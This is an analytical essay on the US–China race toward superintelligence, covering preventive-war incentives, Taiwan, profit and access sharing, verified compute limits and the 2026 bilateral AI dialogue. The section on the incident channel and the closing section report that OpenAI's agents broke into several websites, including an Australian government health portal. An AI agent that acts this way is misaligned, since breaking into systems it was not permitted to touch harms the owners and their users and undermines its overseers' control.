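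China's leaders might also decide that American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney outline how the United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation for sabotage, fortifying its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky but not obviously worse than MAIM without clear rules. But a rival that could no longer see or disrupt the American project by mild means might have to choose between accepting defeat and making a larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

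Other proposals are meant to make sabotage unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, whoever is ahead. In the formula for a preventive attack, resilience lowers *L*. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to prevent it and does not have to guess correctly when it is near.

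### How likely an attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine the variables that create pressure for preventive war, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether the development of AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its benefits or to deny them to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites their work to support the view that neither the United States nor China is likely to start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Most leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating the rival's programme might also be impossible, and an attempt could lead to nuclear war. In the formula, *p* and *s* are low and *C* is high.

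Belief is the easiest of these to change. In the newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up the RAND research by saying that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because telling officials how much AI might change the world also gives them a reason to attack. But keeping officials ignorant would leave them unprepared for AI's other dangers, and they might overreact when they finally noticed its potential, as many Americans did after Sputnik.

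Uncertainty about a rival's progress can make a preventive attack more or less attractive, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes. A leader who does not know how close the rival is may want to act before it is too late, or may be unwilling to risk a war over a danger that might be distant or imaginary. American officials' decisions about China in 1964 fit the second pattern, but those officials did not think their country's survival was at stake.

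### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify such a project, a rival that understood this would have good reason to attack it. The rival could steal the results and keep up if spying on the project were easy, but might use force if spying were hard. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would make it easier to attack.

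A country could escape the trap in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman think each one fails:

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and there is no need to beat them.
- It might conceal its progress, but its electricity use, its chip purchases and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

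The first of these answers is the weakest, because a government might reasonably race against a rival that is not yet paying attention, hoping to finish before the rival starts. Katzke and Futerman would presumably answer that a visible crash programme would alert the rival.

The risk of nuclear retaliation weakens the argument more generally. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might limit an attack to cyber or conventional weapons and trust the United States not to respond with nuclear ones. They note that runners-up in the Intelligence Rising game regularly went to war with the leader, but players face no real retaliation. In the earlier example, if leaders saw a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, attacking would be the worse choice, however strongly they believed in superintelligence. The trap is therefore stronger evidence that a race would invite sabotage and theft than that it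 would lead to open war. It does show that advocates of a race are inconsistent if they treat second place as fatal for their own country but expect a rival to accept it.

### Taiwan

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that a state might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it over Cuba in 1962. This would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, when *p* would suddenly rise and there would be little time to negotiate. Secret cyberattacks could increase the danger, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its weapons or networks, and both sides might expect to win.

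Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. When a government already has another reason to fight, a smaller chance that its rival will build superintelligence is enough to make war attractive. Suppose Chinese leaders expected a war over Taiwan to bring 30 units of losses and 20 units of gains unrelated to AI. They would stay at peace. But if the war also had a 50 per cent chance of stopping an American superintelligence that would do them 95 units of harm, the expected benefit of stopping it would only have to exceed the remaining 10. They would fight once they thought the American project had more than a 21 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent if AI were the only reason for war.

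President Johnson's advisers reasoned in a similar way in 1964, when they kept open the option of attacking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. Interrupting Taiwan's chip production would hurt the United States more than China if American companies depended on it and export controls had already cut China off. But American companies would still have the chips they already owned, so the interruption would do little to stop a project close to success.

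## What could make second place in AI acceptable

A government that expected to keep most of what it values after losing the AI race would have little reason to sabotage its rival's project or fight over Taiwan's chip factories. Several proposals could give it that expectation. They differ in how much more they would let the follower keep, and in whether the follower could still rely on them once the leader was far ahead. Reliability is harder to achieve, because a leader that no longer fears its rival can break a promise with few consequences.

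### Keeping nuclear retaliation secure

A nuclear-armed follower can do much to protect its deterrent without relying on the leader's goodwill. It can pay for decoys, quieter submarines and launch systems cut off from outside networks. These protect the follower for as long as it can improve them about as fast as AI improves the leader's sensors and hacking.

Agreed limits would make second place easier to accept. Two nuclear powers could cap the number of interceptors in orbit, keep submarine-hunting drones out of certain waters, or promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Each could count the other's satellites, but a promise about hacking would be much harder to check, since a government that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage.

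The treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences helped keep Britain's small nuclear force sufficient for deterrence. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, when Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences. Such a limit is therefore most useful to a follower that works to protect its own weapons while the limit lasts.

### Sharing profits or access

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign contracts to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. Companies might agree because they would gain goodwill now and would probably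 never have to pay.

Under this schedule, a company whose profits reached 5 per cent of world output would give away about 16 per cent of them. If the money went to countries in proportion to population, China would receive less than 3 per cent of the profits. Even if profits reached half of world output, China would receive only about 7 per cent of them. Both shares are well below the 40 per cent that the follower needed in the earlier example of Tan's model to remove the incentive for a reckless race.

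The follower might still become rich with a small share of world output. If AI multiplied world output by ten and China's share of it fell from 17 per cent to 10, China would be almost six times as rich as before. But the leader would have grown much faster, and money would not protect China from a leader that could disarm it, so profit-sharing would do more to ease the follower's fear of poverty than its fear of domination.

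A promise to share the profits from AI is easy to cancel. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the non-profit received a large shareholding. A government could also forbid its companies to pay a rival state.

Newer plans would share more than money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules. A leader can cut off access to a model on its own computers within minutes, but chips it has already delivered keep working for years.

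If the leader shares something it cannot take back, it also cannot stop others from misusing it. Canada supplied India with a reactor for peaceful research, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

### Keeping the follower close

The leader could release the parameters of each model after a fixed delay, perhaps six months. The follower would keep every model it had downloaded, even if the releases later stopped. The releases would guarantee the follower a minimum level of capability and make a permanent lead less likely, but they would also give dangerous abilities to criminals and terrorists.

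A follower that stays close may also try harder to win. In most of the race models, competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, similarly says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Keeping the follower close is therefore safest when second place is already tolerable for other reasons.

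The United States mostly tries to keep China further behind. Bessent said in November 2026 that "We must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The Commerce Department has added restrictions on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry called these rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and interfere in China's cooperation with other countries (UDN, *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*).

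### Using AI for defence

AI can also reduce the harm a better-equipped rival could do, by finding and repairing software flaws. In a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. A follower could run similar tools on its own models, but the leader's models might find flaws that the follower's had missed.

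The leader could narrow that gap by letting hospitals, banks and power companies in other countries use a new model to find weaknesses in their own systems before its general release. Any weaknesses they fixed would stay fixed even if the leader later withdrew access. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that AI-based attacks were coming from Chinese models, and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. Staying ahead may protect Americans, but it gives China the same reason to want the lead.

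Some defensive uses of AI, such as missile shields, would make second place worse by weakening the follower's ability to retaliate. Software repair and protection against epidemics are more reassuring, because they help one country without making another more vulnerable.

### Verified limits

States could agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training process, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against that record.

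Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 1 per cent of them for forbidden training, a random check of 300 would find at least one of the misused chips about 95 per cent of the time. Finding undeclared chips would be harder and would require records of chip production and sales as well as satellite pictures.

A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, training that took 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, which would be much easier to hide. States would have to keep lowering the limit, or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

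As Tan expects, inspections can calm a race early on but make it more dangerous near the end. Suppose a state values first place at 100. It could finish three months sooner by skipping some safety tests, but this would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 600. The expected loss from skipping the tests is therefore 6. The table shows what the state would gain from skipping them, before subtracting that loss.

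| What the state knows about its rival | Gain if second place is worth 0 | Gain if second place is worth 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Without inspections: could finish in any month of the next three years | 8 | 0.4 |
| Early inspection: at least two years behind | 0 | 0 |
| Late inspection: one month ahead | 100 | 5 |

If second place is worth nothing, the state skips the tests when it knows little about its rival, runs them after the early inspection, and skips them after the late one. If second place is worth 95, it always runs them. Inspectors could also reduce the danger by reporting only whether each side had obeyed the limit, without revealing how close it was to finishing. Both sides would need to trust the inspectors to keep that secret.

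A verified limit is one of the few measures that could stop the leader from getting far ahead. It works only if other states discover a violation early enough to respond. The 2015 agreement with Iran applied this idea by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. But even good inspections cannot make a powerful state stay in an agreement. The United States abandoned this one in 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

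### Is a secure lead safer?

Some people think the race is safest with a clear leader. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* in 2024, arguing that the United States could use part of a large lead to make superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of a few weeks would leave no time for caution. He thought that once China saw it would lose, the United States could offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

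Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, is a more recent advocate. He co-wrote *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), a book about superintelligence and the superpowers. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, because the leading team can take more safety precautions if either its lead is bigger or the second team has less to lose by staying behind.

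However, a single American company may not be able to use the country's lead over China to slow down. If OpenAI is eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival but only three weeks ahead of Google, it can pause for three weeks before Google catches up. The American companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the government made them. The government would also have to be willing to give up some of the advantage its chip controls had created.

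China's reasons to accept the plan are less obvious. Suppose a close race has a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and China has a 40 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster. If China gives up first place and the leader spends its lead on safety, the chance of disaster falls to 5 per cent. If the leader keeps racing, the chance stays at 30 per cent. The table shows how much second place must be worth before China should accept, on a scale where winning is worth 100.

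| China's view of the leader | If a disaster is worth 0 | If a disaster is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to spend its lead on safety | 53 | 6 |
| Equally likely to spend it or keep racing | 69 | 38 |

A government that fears a disaster much more than domination can accept second place quite easily if it trusts the leader. A government that considers the two equally bad would accept second place only if it kept more than half of what a winner gets, and it would need even more if it doubted the leader.

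The Soviet Union faced a similar offer in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs to international control, but only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, because otherwise it would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while its rival stayed armed. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later. A country that leads in AI and promises concessions later would have a stronger case if it gave up something now, for example by letting foreign inspectors see how it was using its lead.

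### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves, and proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

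Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Within days Trump dismissed new guardrails, and two months later in Shenzhen he said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

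Coordination between American companies would address the problem of the three-week lead, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree to. It would help China less, because a slower American industry could still finish first and keep all the benefits. The evaluators might be more useful to other governments if they could confirm that a company had stopped some dangerous work. This would provide part of the visibility that made mutual restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evaluators would have to be independent enough for Chinese officials to believe them, and the company could still ask the evaluators to leave.

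### What the United States and China have agreed

China's Commerce Ministry said the Chinese and US governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the regular dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

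Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

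Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but no written statement from the meeting included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check.

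The dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The only known results of the autumn's diplomacy are therefore a plan for an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

A working incident channel between the US and China could still prevent a war that nobody wanted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government health portal. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an accident was not an attack.

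Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to share them. A hotline works only if officials believe what they hear, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also claim it was an accident. Sharing logs, or agreeing in advance on what evidence to provide, would make a truthful explanation more convincing.

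All of this lowers the risk of a disaster during the race and may create habits that larger agreements would need, but it doesn't increase what the follower keeps after losing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely" for now. He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because Trump believes the United States is ahead, which gives some support to Buchanan's view of what a lead makes possible. But after Shenzhen, Trump still told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

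Military and nuclear talks may matter more to whether second place is acceptable. The Chinese and US armed forces discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and in Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). If that plan came to include limits on missile defences or on hacking nuclear command systems, it would protect the loser's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is what it most needs to keep.

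### Countries behind both leaders

Britain and France can each threaten nuclear retaliation, but neither has a company of its own whose models match the best American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and France's Mistral trails the leaders. The small British and French arsenals could also become vulnerable to AI sooner than those of the United States, Russia or China, so both countries especially need AI that can help protect their submarines and communications.

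Most other countries have no nuclear weapons either, and depend even more on what the leaders choose to share. The table compares their main options.

| Option | Likely quality of the AI | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| National capacity | Months or years behind | Foreign chip suppliers, but only slowly |
| Pooled project | Possibly closer to the leaders | Partners, by excluding a member |
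| Access to a model on the leader's computers | As good as the leader is willing to sell | The leader, within minutes |
| Access to a copy on the country's own computers | Good at first, then increasingly out of date | Nobody, though the leader could stop the updates |

France plans to spend roughly €7–8 billion a year on its nuclear forces until 2030, and it does not have to spend more whenever Russia builds another missile. A country that wants the best AI model has to keep up with the leaders' spending. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for several very large AI data centres, which is less than 4 per cent of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Even if European countries pooled their money, they would therefore come closer to having enough AI for their needs than to matching the leaders. A country could also run a good open-weight model on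 its own chips for much less and stay perhaps four to seven months behind the leaders.

The satellite navigation system Galileo shows what countries can achieve by pooling resources and how long it can take. European governments did not want to depend on GPS, which the American military controls, so they decided in the early 2000s to build their own system. Galileo began its first services in 2016. Britain helped pay for it but lost its place in the secure part of the system when it left the European Union. A joint AI project that took 15 years would probably come too late. Members of any such project would also need to agree in advance what would happen to a country that left.

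Guaranteed access is quicker, but it may not hold in a dispute. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Ukrainian users lost access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Britain's arrangement for Trident is a better example to follow, because a prime minister could still launch the missiles already on patrol after a quarrel with Washington. A copy of a leading AI model in a British data centre would give similar protection for some months, before it started to become outdated. American companies would be reluctant to agree, because each extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal the model.

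Countries that supply something the leaders need can bargain for better terms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use. Cutting off supplies would take effect slowly, however, because factories can keep using the machines they have. ASML also depends on American parts. Trading access to these products for local copies of the best models would probably achieve more than threatening an embargo.

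These countries also have a stake in agreements they did not negotiate. An American company's agents breached Australia's health portal, but the planned incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. China says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. That may appeal to governments outside both camps, but a UN body could not inspect American or Chinese data centres without the host government's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models from several countries. Warnings from such institutes would give countries behind both leaders some time to repair their own systems, whichever leader had built the model.
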